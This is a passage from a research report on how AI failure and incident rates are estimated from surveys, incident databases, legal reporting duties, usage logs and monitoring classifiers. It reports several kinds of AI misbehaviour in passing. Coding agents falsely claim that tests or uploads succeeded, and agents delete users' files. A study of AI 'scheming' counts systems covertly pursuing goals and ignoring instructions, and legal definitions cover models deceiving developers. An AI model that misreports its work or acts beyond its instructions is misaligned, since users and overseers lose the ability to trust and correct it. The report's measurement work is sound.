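Their evidence came from studies that compared what people said about drug use with tests of their hair or urine. In one, 85 of 114 arrestees tested positive for cocaine. Sixty-one people falsely denied using it, and nobody falsely claimed to. This is good evidence that people hide illegal behaviour, but it can't rule out a small false-positive rate. Only 29 arrestees tested negative, so finding no false claims among them is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%. A rate of 1.3% could produce the gun survey's entire result.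 In another study that Kleck and Gertz cite, one person out of 86, or 1.2%, reported drug use that the test didn't confirm.

Kleck and Gertz also pointed to a second survey, which put the number of gun uses at 2.45 million. The agreement rules out a fluke, but respondents could have made the same mistake in both surveys. *Defensive Gun Uses* supports Hemenway on the main point, which is that a small proportion of false reports can produce a large overestimate even if every true user denies using a gun. Suppose 1% of people are true users and half of them deny it. False reports will outnumber the denials if just over 0.5% of everyone else wrongly says yes.

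Hemenway showed that a survey can be badly wrong about a rare event, but the formula alone can't show that a particular survey is. That requires measuring the false positives or comparing the result with independent records. AI surveys are more exposed to the problem than the gun survey was if one click counts as a report of a serious injury, with no follow-up questions or call-back. Researchers could estimate the false-positive rate by asking about an event that can't have happened, such as an error by an AI product that doesn't exist. The share of respondents who report it would be a rough guide, since people may answer some questions more carelessly than others.

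### Why a few answers decide the average loss

Financial losses are usually very uneven, so the average is a poor guide to a typical case. Suppose that out of 100 companies hit by AI errors, 90 lose $10,000 each, nine lose $500,000 each and one loses $50 million. The median loss is $10,000, but the average is $554,000, and without the largest loss it would be about $55,000. If the executive reporting the largest loss adds an extra zero by mistake, the average rises to about $5 million.

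Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research found this weakness in surveys of cybercrime. Their 2011 paper, *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, points out that when a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each dollar a respondent reports adds $200,000 to the estimated national total. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission excluded the answers of two of its roughly 5,000 respondents, which would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated total loss and tripled it. One of the two had reported losing $999,999 to "theft of intellectual property", which isn't identity theft. Even without them, the commission's estimates fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008.

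Mistakes in such surveys don't cancel out, because someone who lost $1,000 can understate the loss by $1,000 at most but can overstate it by any amount. The useful sample also shrinks if few people suffer losses. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a survey of 1,000 people covers a crime that affects 2% of them, so only 20 people have a loss to report. If losses are as concentrated as American wealth, about half of the estimated total will come from one person.

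An estimate can also be too low even when every answer is honest, because most samples miss the largest losses. Surveys of wealth have the same problem. A random sample of 1,000 American households has about a one in ten chance of including any of the richest 0.01%, who own about 11% of the country's wealth. The Federal Reserve therefore adds an extra sample of rich households to its survey of household finances. None of the AI surveys described so far includes an equivalent sample of companies with large losses.

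Florêncio and Herley suggest dividing the average by the median as a simple check for concentration. For American wealth the ratio is about four, and they consider ordinary samples inadequate at that level. A 2007 survey of phishing found an average loss of $857 and a median of $200, a ratio of 4.3. Florêncio and Herley would discard any estimate published without a median or another measure of concentration.

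### EY's $4.4 million

The most widely reported estimate of losses from AI comes from the accounting and consulting firm EY, which sells products for managing AI risk. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives with some responsibility for AI at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Ninety-nine percent reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% put them above $1 million. EY "conservatively estimated" the average loss at $4.4 million.

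EY's article on the results, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, gives a total of $4.3 billion for the 975 respondents, which equals the average multiplied by 975. Sterling's Reuters article, *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025), gives the total as $4.4 billion. Unlike the cybercrime surveys, EY did not scale its total up to companies outside the sample.

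The press release describes an anonymous online survey but does not give a median, a reference period or the wording of the question about losses. It is also unclear whether EY accepted several executives from one company. If a chief executive and a chief technology officer both reported the same $20 million loss, the total counts it twice.

In the article, EY compares firms that lost $1 million or less with firms that lost more than $10 million. This suggests that respondents chose a range instead of typing an amount. Ranges prevent one absurd answer from distorting the average, so the cybercrime surveys' worst problem may not apply. But the analyst has to choose a dollar amount to represent each range, and the top range has no upper limit.

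In an invented example, 35 of 100 companies choose "up to $1 million", 50 choose "$1 million to $10 million" and 15 choose "more than $10 million". Taking the lowest value in each range gives an average loss of $2 million. Using $0.5 million, $5 million and $10 million instead gives $4.2 million. If the 15 companies in the top range lost $50 million each, the average rises to $10.2 million. The same answers can therefore support averages that differ by a factor of five. EY may have used the word "conservatively" to mean that it chose low values.

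Many of the losses may also have nothing to do with wrong AI output. Respondents most often said their companies had been hurt by non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). A company can miss its climate target because its AI uses a lot of electricity, even if the AI never gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action. EY's *Organizations advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025), the press release for Singapore, reports that 53% of respondents worldwide also named hallucinations or misinformation in AI-generated content. EY doesn't divide the $4.4 million among these risks, so nobody can tell how much of it came from errors.

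The national results rest on far fewer answers. For the UK, EY (2025) reported an average loss of $3.9 million from 100 respondents. If respondents typed in amounts, one company claiming $50 million would account for $0.5 million of that average, as much as the whole gap between the UK and global averages. The UK release describes the 55% of companies that lost more than $1 million as "nearly two-thirds". In Singapore, "all companies" reported losses, but EY surveyed only 30 executives there. Even if EY had picked them at random, 30 out of 30 would be compatible with a true share of about 90%.

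EY's survey shows that nearly all of these executives believe AI has cost their companies money, and that most believe it has cost more than $1 million. A few extreme answers can't distort these shares of respondents much. The $4.4 million figure is much weaker evidence, and it shouldn't serve as the expected cost of AI errors at a company, especially one with revenue far below $1 billion.

### What a survey would have to ask

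A survey can support a failure or incident rate if it asks for the numbers that the calculations above had to assume. For AI-drafted safety procedures, four questions would cover most of them:

1. In the past month, since a stated date, how many times did you carry out a job using a procedure that AI had helped draft?
2. On how many separate occasions in that month did a mistake in such a procedure lead to an injury, damage or a near miss?
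3. For each occasion, how many people saw it, including you?
4. What happened in the worst case, what did the procedure say, and what did the mistake cost?

Suppose 500 workers report 20,000 uses of AI and 30 sightings of failures. Several workers may have seen the same failure, so the pollster counts each sighting as one divided by the number of witnesses, which gives a total of six distinct events. The incident rate is then 0.03% of uses, while as many as 6% of respondents saw something go wrong.

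The pollster should divide the total number of events by the total number of uses. If one worker reports two events in ten uses and another reports two in 990, their personal rates are 20% and 0.2%, which average 10.1%. But together they had four events in 1,000 uses, or 0.4%.

People remember their use of technology poorly, so a company with usage records should take the first number from those records. The description of the worst case matters most for rare and costly events. It lets a researcher remove reports that don't fit the definition, as the Federal Trade Commission did with its two respondents, and recognise when two people are describing the same accident. If the survey asks about money, the pollster should publish the median and the largest answer alongside the average, and say how many people reported a loss.

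## Incident databases

Incident databases consist entirely of case histories, while surveys collect some when they ask respondents to describe what went wrong. The databases usually give far more detail about each event than a survey does, but they cover only events that somebody made public.

### How two databases collect their entries

Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide what each document shows. An entry covers one event or connected episode, however many articles describe it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the tests for a new entry. Editors must be able to say what happened and to whom. They must also judge that the harm probably wouldn't have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The source must describe real harm or a credible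 chain of events that nearly caused it.

An event counts as near harm here only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't qualify either.

Editors of the AI Incident Database record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true, which is why many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the spring of 2026. By mid-November, the highest incident number on the database's front page was 1828, though the total may be slightly lower because editors retire duplicates.

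This growth partly reflects what the editors chose to research. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated videos around an election there prompted the editors to search older local coverage. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

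The OECD's monitor collects and classifies news reports automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related group as an incident if harm occurred, a hazard if harm could plausibly occur, or unrelated news. The software adds new articles to an entry for four days. Later articles about the same event are likely to become a separate entry, so coverage of a lawsuit filed months after an accident can make one incident look like two.

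Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in spring 2026. By mid-November, the monitor listed about 18,935 of the two combined. In one recent incident, an AI assistant deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. The monitor also includes entries that involve no AI failure. It lists the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as a recent incident, and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years as a hazard.

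The AI Incident Database also contains many events in which AI worked as its user intended. Atherton files 27 of the 148 new incidents under scams, impersonation and fraud. When a scammer uses AI to fake a voice convincingly, for example, the AI has done what the scammer wanted. Even if the database were complete, its incident count would therefore not be a count of AI failures.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of database. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC, another public repository, supplied 141, and the AI Incident Database supplied 47. A researcher who had used only the AI Incident Database might have concluded that such incidents were rare.

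### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident has to pass to enter a database:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and somebody could notice it.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
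6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition.

Suppose that in one year AI causes 10,000 costly billing errors and 100 serious injuries at a country's workplaces. The shares in this table are invented:

| Filter | Billing errors that pass | Billing errors left | Injuries that pass | Injuries left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10,000 | | 100 |
| Detection | 60% | 6,000 | 100% | 100 |
| Attribution | 50% | 3,000 | 50% | 50 |
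| Recording | 40% | 1,200 | 100% | 50 |
| Disclosure | 5% | 60 | 60% | 30 |
| Capture | 50% | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Scope | 80% | 24 | 100% | 24 |

The database ends up with 24 billing errors and 24 injuries, although the billing errors were 100 times as common. The final count is proportional to the share of incidents that passes each filter. If companies disclosed 10% of their recorded billing errors instead of 5%, the database would contain 48 of them, even though AI failed no more often.

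Nobody has measured what share of AI failures reaches the databases, so analysts can't scale a database count up to a true total. Mengesha and colleagues expect a consistent pattern in which failures are recorded. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer has a good chance of being recorded, especially if the victim speaks up. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has very little chance. Most errors in ordinary office work are probably closer to the second case, since they are undramatic and the employer has no reason to publicise them.

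### What companies and users make public

The disclosure filter has the best evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the two databases with AIAAIC and compared the incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The study collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved.

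After the researchers merged the three databases, 9,001 incidents remained, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor. The monitor alone had listed 9,218 several months earlier. The researchers had removed its duplicates and reports without actual harm, and had merged events that also appeared in the other two databases. A raw count from the monitor can therefore far overstate the number of separate events, even if the monitor misses most of the harm that occurs.

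Of the 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after the event, half belonged to a type of risk that the company disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

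These omissions may be legal, because harm to outsiders may not matter to investors. The test for disclosure was also generous, since a filing passed if it mentioned the incident's risk type, one of 24 broad categories, and a general sentence about the company's AI could be enough. Even when any warning about AI harm counted, 26% of the incidents remained undisclosed. Databases that relied on companies' own reports would be nearly empty, but the study can't show how many incidents companies have kept quiet, because all 1,901 were already public.

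Users are another source. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for cases of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its user or developer doesn't share, and for related behaviour, such as ignoring direct instructions. From 183,420 transcripts, shared as screenshots or chat links, they identified 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

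Journalists would probably have ignored most of these incidents, because a coding agent that deletes somebody's files rarely makes the news. Searching X doesn't rely on news coverage, but it has other problems. People who post about AI on X aren't typical workers, and users can fake screenshots, though not links to shared chats. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, but this isn't a failure rate, because the search targeted posts about suspicious behaviour.

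The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. Heavier use of AI agents might explain it, but the study did not measure how many tasks people gave them.

### Legal duties to report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, require companies to disclose incidents that they would otherwise keep to themselves. These requirements apply to few of the failures covered in workplace surveys.

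| Duty | Who reports | What counts | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities | Main rules for these systems postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | In force |
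| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | California Office of Emergency Services | In force |

High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has given standalone systems of this kind another 16 months to comply, until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament adopted the changes in June 2026, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that they mainly bought time. It is unclear whether companies must start reporting incidents before the other rules for high-risk systems apply.

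Oversight of general-purpose models is further along. In November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

SB 53 has a much higher threshold. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury.
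- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last can be reportable before anyone is harmed. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition in a law that takes effect in January 2027.

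If a worker lost a finger because of a faulty AI-drafted lockout procedure, the injury would almost certainly fall outside SB 53. It might not be reportable in the EU either, since a general drafting assistant is probably not a high-risk system. Neither SB 53 nor the EU law requires authorities to publish individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's reports go to different authorities, with no duty to combine them. More mandatory reporting could therefore leave the public databases almost unchanged.

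### Harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues estimate total harm and exposure separately for two periods, then compare their growth to find out whether a rising count reflects heavier use or more harmful systems. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per use has increased.

In their main example, they count conversations in which a US user sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It also estimated how many cases each entry covered, for a total of two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

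The number of entries rose sixfold, but the assessed number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. Six of the 2025 entries described individual cases, three described safety tests, and the other three each summarised many cases. Two of these summaries account for nearly all of the increase in cases. One drew on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other drew on an assessment of chatbot personas that promote self-harm and other dangers.

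The OECD monitor had the opposite problem. It returned eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing summaries and duplicates left one distinct case for 2024 and three for 2025.

They therefore estimated the totals from other sources, including figures on chatbot use and OpenAI's own data on sensitive conversations:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
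| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7-fold |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | About 0.55 times |

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that chatbots became safer per use even though total harm increased. They print the calculation upside down, as 3/1.7, but their result of 0.55 is right.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures, which the researchers applied to every chatbot. They assumed that about 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The fall in harm per use was therefore an assumption, which the database entries did not test. OpenAI measured responses in particularly challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones.

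Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. When they allowed for errors in the estimates, they found a 59% chance that exposure had risen while harm per use fell, a 10% chance that harm per use had risen without a fall in exposure, and a 32% chance that the data couldn't settle the matter. The example still shows how counts can mislead, because somebody who looked only at the databases would have seen harm increase between threefold and 55,000-fold, depending on the database and on how they treated summaries.

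### Causes judged from news stories

Researchers also use database entries to study why AI fails at work. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the research company Nokia Bell Labs, found that 83% of workplace incidents stem from a mismatch between what workers want from AI and what they get. The abstract refers to 1,524 incident reports, which are mostly news articles, often several about the same event. The methods section counts 1,387 reports of 286 workplace incidents, or about five per incident.

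The researchers started with 1,256 entries from the AI Incident Database and used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to identify which had happened at work. They compared its answers on 100 entries with their own. Agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.85 after they rewrote the instructions to fix the model's errors, but they measured this on the same 100 entries, so the model may do worse on the rest.

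They also asked 202 workers which traits they would want from AI in familiar tasks, using 12 pairs of opposites such as practical and imaginative. GPT-5 matched 214 of the incidents to these tasks. Based on the news reports, it judged that in 179 of them the AI had shown a trait workers didn't want, and that the incident would not have happened if the AI had shown the opposite trait. The 83% appears to be 179 out of 214.

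The figure is a share of publicised incidents that matched one of the studied tasks, so it doesn't measure how often AI fails at work. It also depends on a language model's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, based on articles by journalists who may not have known the technical cause. Some traits make a mismatch easy to find. For example, workers often wanted AI to be precise, and almost any wrong answer can count as imprecise.

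The more basic problem is that there is no comparison group. If the same mismatches were present in 83% of the uses in which nothing went wrong, they would not help explain the incidents. To find out, the researchers would need a sample of uneventful uses, and incident databases don't contain any.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74% of the mismatches to developers because a separate group of 197 developers preferred the traits that workers didn't want. Those developers had not necessarily built any of the systems involved. The figure is stronger evidence that the surveyed developers and workers preferred different traits than it is of who caused the incidents.

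### When one source feeds another

An incident database sometimes draws on the same evidence as a survey, so an entry that matches a survey's finding may not independently confirm it. *Heightened Security Risks in AI Agent Adoption*, an entry in the OECD monitor, is based largely on news about SailPoint's survey. The monitor labels it an incident, although the survey's figures describe no particular event. Two outlets ran SailPoint's press release under the same headline, and the monitor's software classified one copy as an incident and the other as a hazard.

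The monitor also labels a survey finding by the company SHL as an incident. The entry, dated 9 November 2026, consists of the finding that employers had asked 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI to come back.

Overlap between sources also undermines capture-recapture, a method for estimating how many events every source has missed. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients:

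estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

Suppose database A contains 40 incidents, database B contains 30, and 12 appear in both. B then contains 30% of A's incidents (12 of 40). If B also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 100 (30 / 0.30). The two databases together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other, and that all incidents are about equally easy to find. Neither assumption holds for AI incident databases, because they draw on much the same news. Suppose the true total is 400, but only 100 incidents reach the news. If A finds 40 of those 100 and B independently finds 30, they will again share about 12, and the estimate will again be 100. That is the correct number of incidents in the news, but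 it leaves out the other 300.

Copying lowers the estimate further. If volunteers copy eight incidents from database B into A, A grows to 48 and the overlap to 20. The estimate falls from 100 to 72 (48 × 30 ÷ 20), although the only change is that A is more complete. Poor matching raises the estimate. If an analyst recognises only eight of the original 12 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the estimate becomes 150.

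Combining a news-based database with posts from X would reduce dependence on journalists. But if the news mostly covers injuries and X users mostly post about coding agents, the lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be too high. If they don't overlap at all, the formula divides by zero. An entry based on a survey can't be matched to anything, because it doesn't identify an event.

### Databases compared with surveys

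Databases are much better than surveys at establishing what happened in a particular case. An entry typically names the system, the organisation that used it, the harm and the date, and links to documents readers can check. It can be corrected after a court ruling or an investigator's report. By contrast, nobody can trace the serious injuries reported by respondents to TRADESAFE's survey.

A database can also provide a lower bound. If 24 entries describe separate injuries, and investigators have confirmed AI's role in each, then at least 24 such injuries occurred. An unchecked total is not a lower bound, because editors record allegations and the software creates duplicates. Harm may also have occurred even if the database has no entries for it, because the filters may have excluded every case.

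Surveys can record events that never became public. In the invented example, staff noticed 3,000 billing errors and blamed AI for them, but only 60 were disclosed and 24 entered the database. A survey of the staff could pick up some of the 2,940 undisclosed errors. It would still miss the 4,000 errors that nobody detected, and it would add false reports and memory errors.

A survey could also help estimate how many incidents the databases miss. Pollsters could ask everyone who describes an AI incident whether a newspaper, court or regulator had published anything about it. If one of 50 respondents said yes, databases that rely on public reports would miss about 98% of the incidents that workers know of. Fifty respondents would give only a rough estimate, but if the sample were random and every answer accurate, a published share above about 11% would be unlikely to produce a result this low.

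## Usage logs and automated monitoring

Usage logs can show how many times people used an AI system, because software can record every request, including those nobody complains about. Incident databases and most surveys lack this count.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a log can contain. It covers almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents, drawn from more than 700 public code repositories. The logs include 229,000 prompts, the agents' replies and 2 million tool calls, which are actions such as editing a file or running a command. The developers had installed a tool that saves each session, links it to the code the developer finally saved, or "committed", and marks which lines the agent wrote. An AI office assistant's log could similarly contain drafts, the edits people made to them, actions they reversed and automatic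 alerts.

Analysts can calculate many different rates from one set of logs:

| What Baumann and colleagues counted | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer objects to the agent's last response | Prompts | 46% |
| Agent's code never reaches the commit | Lines the agent wrote | 41% |
| Session scores below 50 out of 100 for success | Sessions | 12.5% |
| Developer interrupts the agent | Turns | 4.5% |
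| Scanner flags a new security flaw where an agent wrote nearly everything | Committed lines | 0.047% |

None of these directly measures the share of outputs that were wrong. The amount of AI code developers keep is as poor a guide to errors as the editing in Epoch AI's survey. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65% of its lines survived, compared with 56% where the developer also wrote some of the code. Yet the scanner flagged about three times as many new security flaws per line in the first group. Baumann and colleagues suggest that developers in those sessions may have checked the code less closely. An employer who judged quality by the share of AI text that staff keep could therefore reward careless review.

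### Building a failure rate

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took all the steps needed to turn logs into a failure rate, using 20,574 coding sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat.

Before counting AI failures in usage logs, an analyst has to decide what counts as one. Tang and colleagues counted breakdowns that the developer visibly objected to, such as an agent ignoring an instruction or announcing a fix that didn't work. They did not count cases where a developer fixed the code without objecting. About 15% of the breakdowns they counted were caused by a vague or incomplete instruction, so in some of them the agent did nothing unreasonable.

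A company with millions of conversations would normally analyse a random sample. Tang and colleagues analysed every session they could get, but these came only from developers who publish their logs. These developers tend to be early adopters, and their public projects may differ from private company work.

The analyst then labels each case using fixed rules, human reviewers or a language model. The security scanner in SWE-chat uses rules to search for known risky patterns. This takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it misses any pattern not on the list. People understand context better but are slow. Tang and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which found 29,896 possible episodes. When they had the model check each one against the quoted evidence, it rejected nearly half, leaving 16,118. Without this check, the failure count would have been 85% higher. In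 some of the rejected cases, the model had labelled the agent's behaviour as a failure although the developer hadn't minded it. In others, it had attributed a problem to the agent without access to the relevant files.

People also have to check the model's labels. Two experts read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). They also read 30 whole sessions to look for missed episodes, and rated the model's coverage 1.77 on average on a scale from 0 to 2. That suggests the model missed few episodes, but the rating can't be converted into a number of missed episodes. The model was much worse at judging severity, matching the experts in 64 of 100 cases.

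Finally, the analyst divides the number of episodes by the amount of use, such as the number of developer messages. Tang and colleagues found about 13 episodes per 100 messages in code editors and five per 100 in command-line tools, where developers type instructions into a text window. Baumann and colleagues' 46% also comes from a command-line tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, but is about nine times as high. The two studies cover partly different sessions, but their definitions probably explain most of the gap. Baumann and colleagues counted every prompt containing a correction, rejection or failure report, whereas Tang and colleagues counted each breakdown once, however many messages the developer spent on it, and excluded those with weak evidence.

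Even with a fixed definition, the rate can fall without any improvement in AI if people switch to tools with lower rates. Tang and colleagues found that episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while command-line sessions became more common in their data. Suppose the share of messages that come from editors drops from half one year to a fifth the next. The combined rate would fall from about 9.2 to 6.7 per 100 messages, even if neither kind of tool got any better. To separate the two effects, an analyst has to calculate the trend for each kind of tool.

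### When most flags are wrong

Most companies have too many conversations for people to read, so they use a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Suppose a chatbot handles 1 million conversations and gives a harmful answer in 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity):

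| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. Reporting the share of flagged conversations as the failure rate would make failures look about eleven times as common as they are. False positives outnumber true reports of rare events in surveys for the same reason, but a company with logs can check its flags by reading the conversations.

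If reviewers read a random 500 of the flagged conversations, they will find about 41 harmful ones. From that, the company can estimate that the classifier caught roughly 640 to 1,160 harmful conversations, a useful range around the true 900. The number it missed is much harder to estimate. Reviewers who read 500 unflagged conversations will find nothing harmful about 95% of the time, and that result would still be consistent with as many as 6,000 missed cases. On average, they would have to read nearly 10,000 unflagged conversations to find one missed case.

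Small changes to the classifier can also look like changes in the chatbot. An update that lowers specificity from 99% to 98.9% will add 999 false flags, almost as many as there are harmful conversations. The total number of flags will rise by 9% even though the chatbot's answers are no worse.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups. Based on about 800 million weekly users, the technology news site The Decoder calculated that these shares represented about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

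The shares are smaller when the unit is a message instead of a person. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. A classifier with 99% specificity would wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, or 20 times that share, so OpenAI must have used a far more specific classifier or corrected for false flags. The company acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to catch enough real cases, but its post gives no error rates. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably for events this rare.

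These percentages count people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT responded well, so they measure exposure. For failures in real conversations, OpenAI published only a relative change. After it updated its models and safeguards, responses about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65% less often. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant response a week, 42,000 would still get a poor one in the first case and 4,200 in the second. Without the actual rates, Mengesha and colleagues had to rely on assumptions in their case study of chatbots and self-harm.

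OpenAI published absolute scores from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated model met the company's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

Clinicians also don't fully agree on what makes a good response. When they rated the model's answers on these subjects, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A classifier that perfectly copied one clinician would still disagree with another in about a quarter of cases. In a 2026 update, OpenAI adds that signs of risk can be spread over several messages or mixed into ordinary conversation, so a classifier that checks messages one at a time will miss some of them.

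### Failures that set off no alert

Ordinary monitoring software alerts engineers when a system crashes, slows down or returns an error code. A fluent wrong answer triggers none of these alerts. For example, an Air Canada chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. A standard log would probably have shown a normal, completed conversation. The error became public because the passenger took the airline to a tribunal, which found Air Canada liable.

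*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 19 of 36 publicly verifiable incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were silent, compared with none of the four infrastructure failures.

The 36 incidents came from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, companies' own accounts, and the press. Bajaj selected incidents with documented harm and acknowledges that this favours severe ones. The selection could distort the 53% in either direction. Faults that engineers fix within minutes of an alert will rarely end up in court, so failures that set off alerts are probably underrepresented, while failures that nobody discovered are missing entirely.

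A second engineer independently labelled the type of failure in 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but Bajaj alone judged whether each incident was silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of the evaluation system, a type that is silent by Bajaj's definition. Excluding that type leaves 14 silent incidents out of 31, or 45%. The collection also includes the UK Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved conventional accounting software, not AI. Bajaj's figures are good evidence that harmful failures can escape monitoring, but they don't show what share of all AI failures do.

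Coding agents can also hide failures by reporting success. In 23% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' study, the agent misdescribed its work, for instance by claiming that a test or an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. Monitoring software that accepts the agent's closing message without checking it would count these tasks as completed.

### What happens after the log ends

Logs are better at showing a wrong action than the harm it later causes. For 91% of the episodes, Tang and colleagues couldn't tell from the conversation whether the problem was ever resolved. According to the model's labels, 90.5% of episodes did no harm beyond extra effort or lost trust for the developer, and 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent deleted work the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history. But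 the model got severity wrong more often than any other label. A session log also can't show a bug that reaches customers a month later.

The low severity also depended on people paying attention. In 91% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. It corrected itself unprompted in 3%. The same agents might do more lasting damage in a workplace where nobody watches them.

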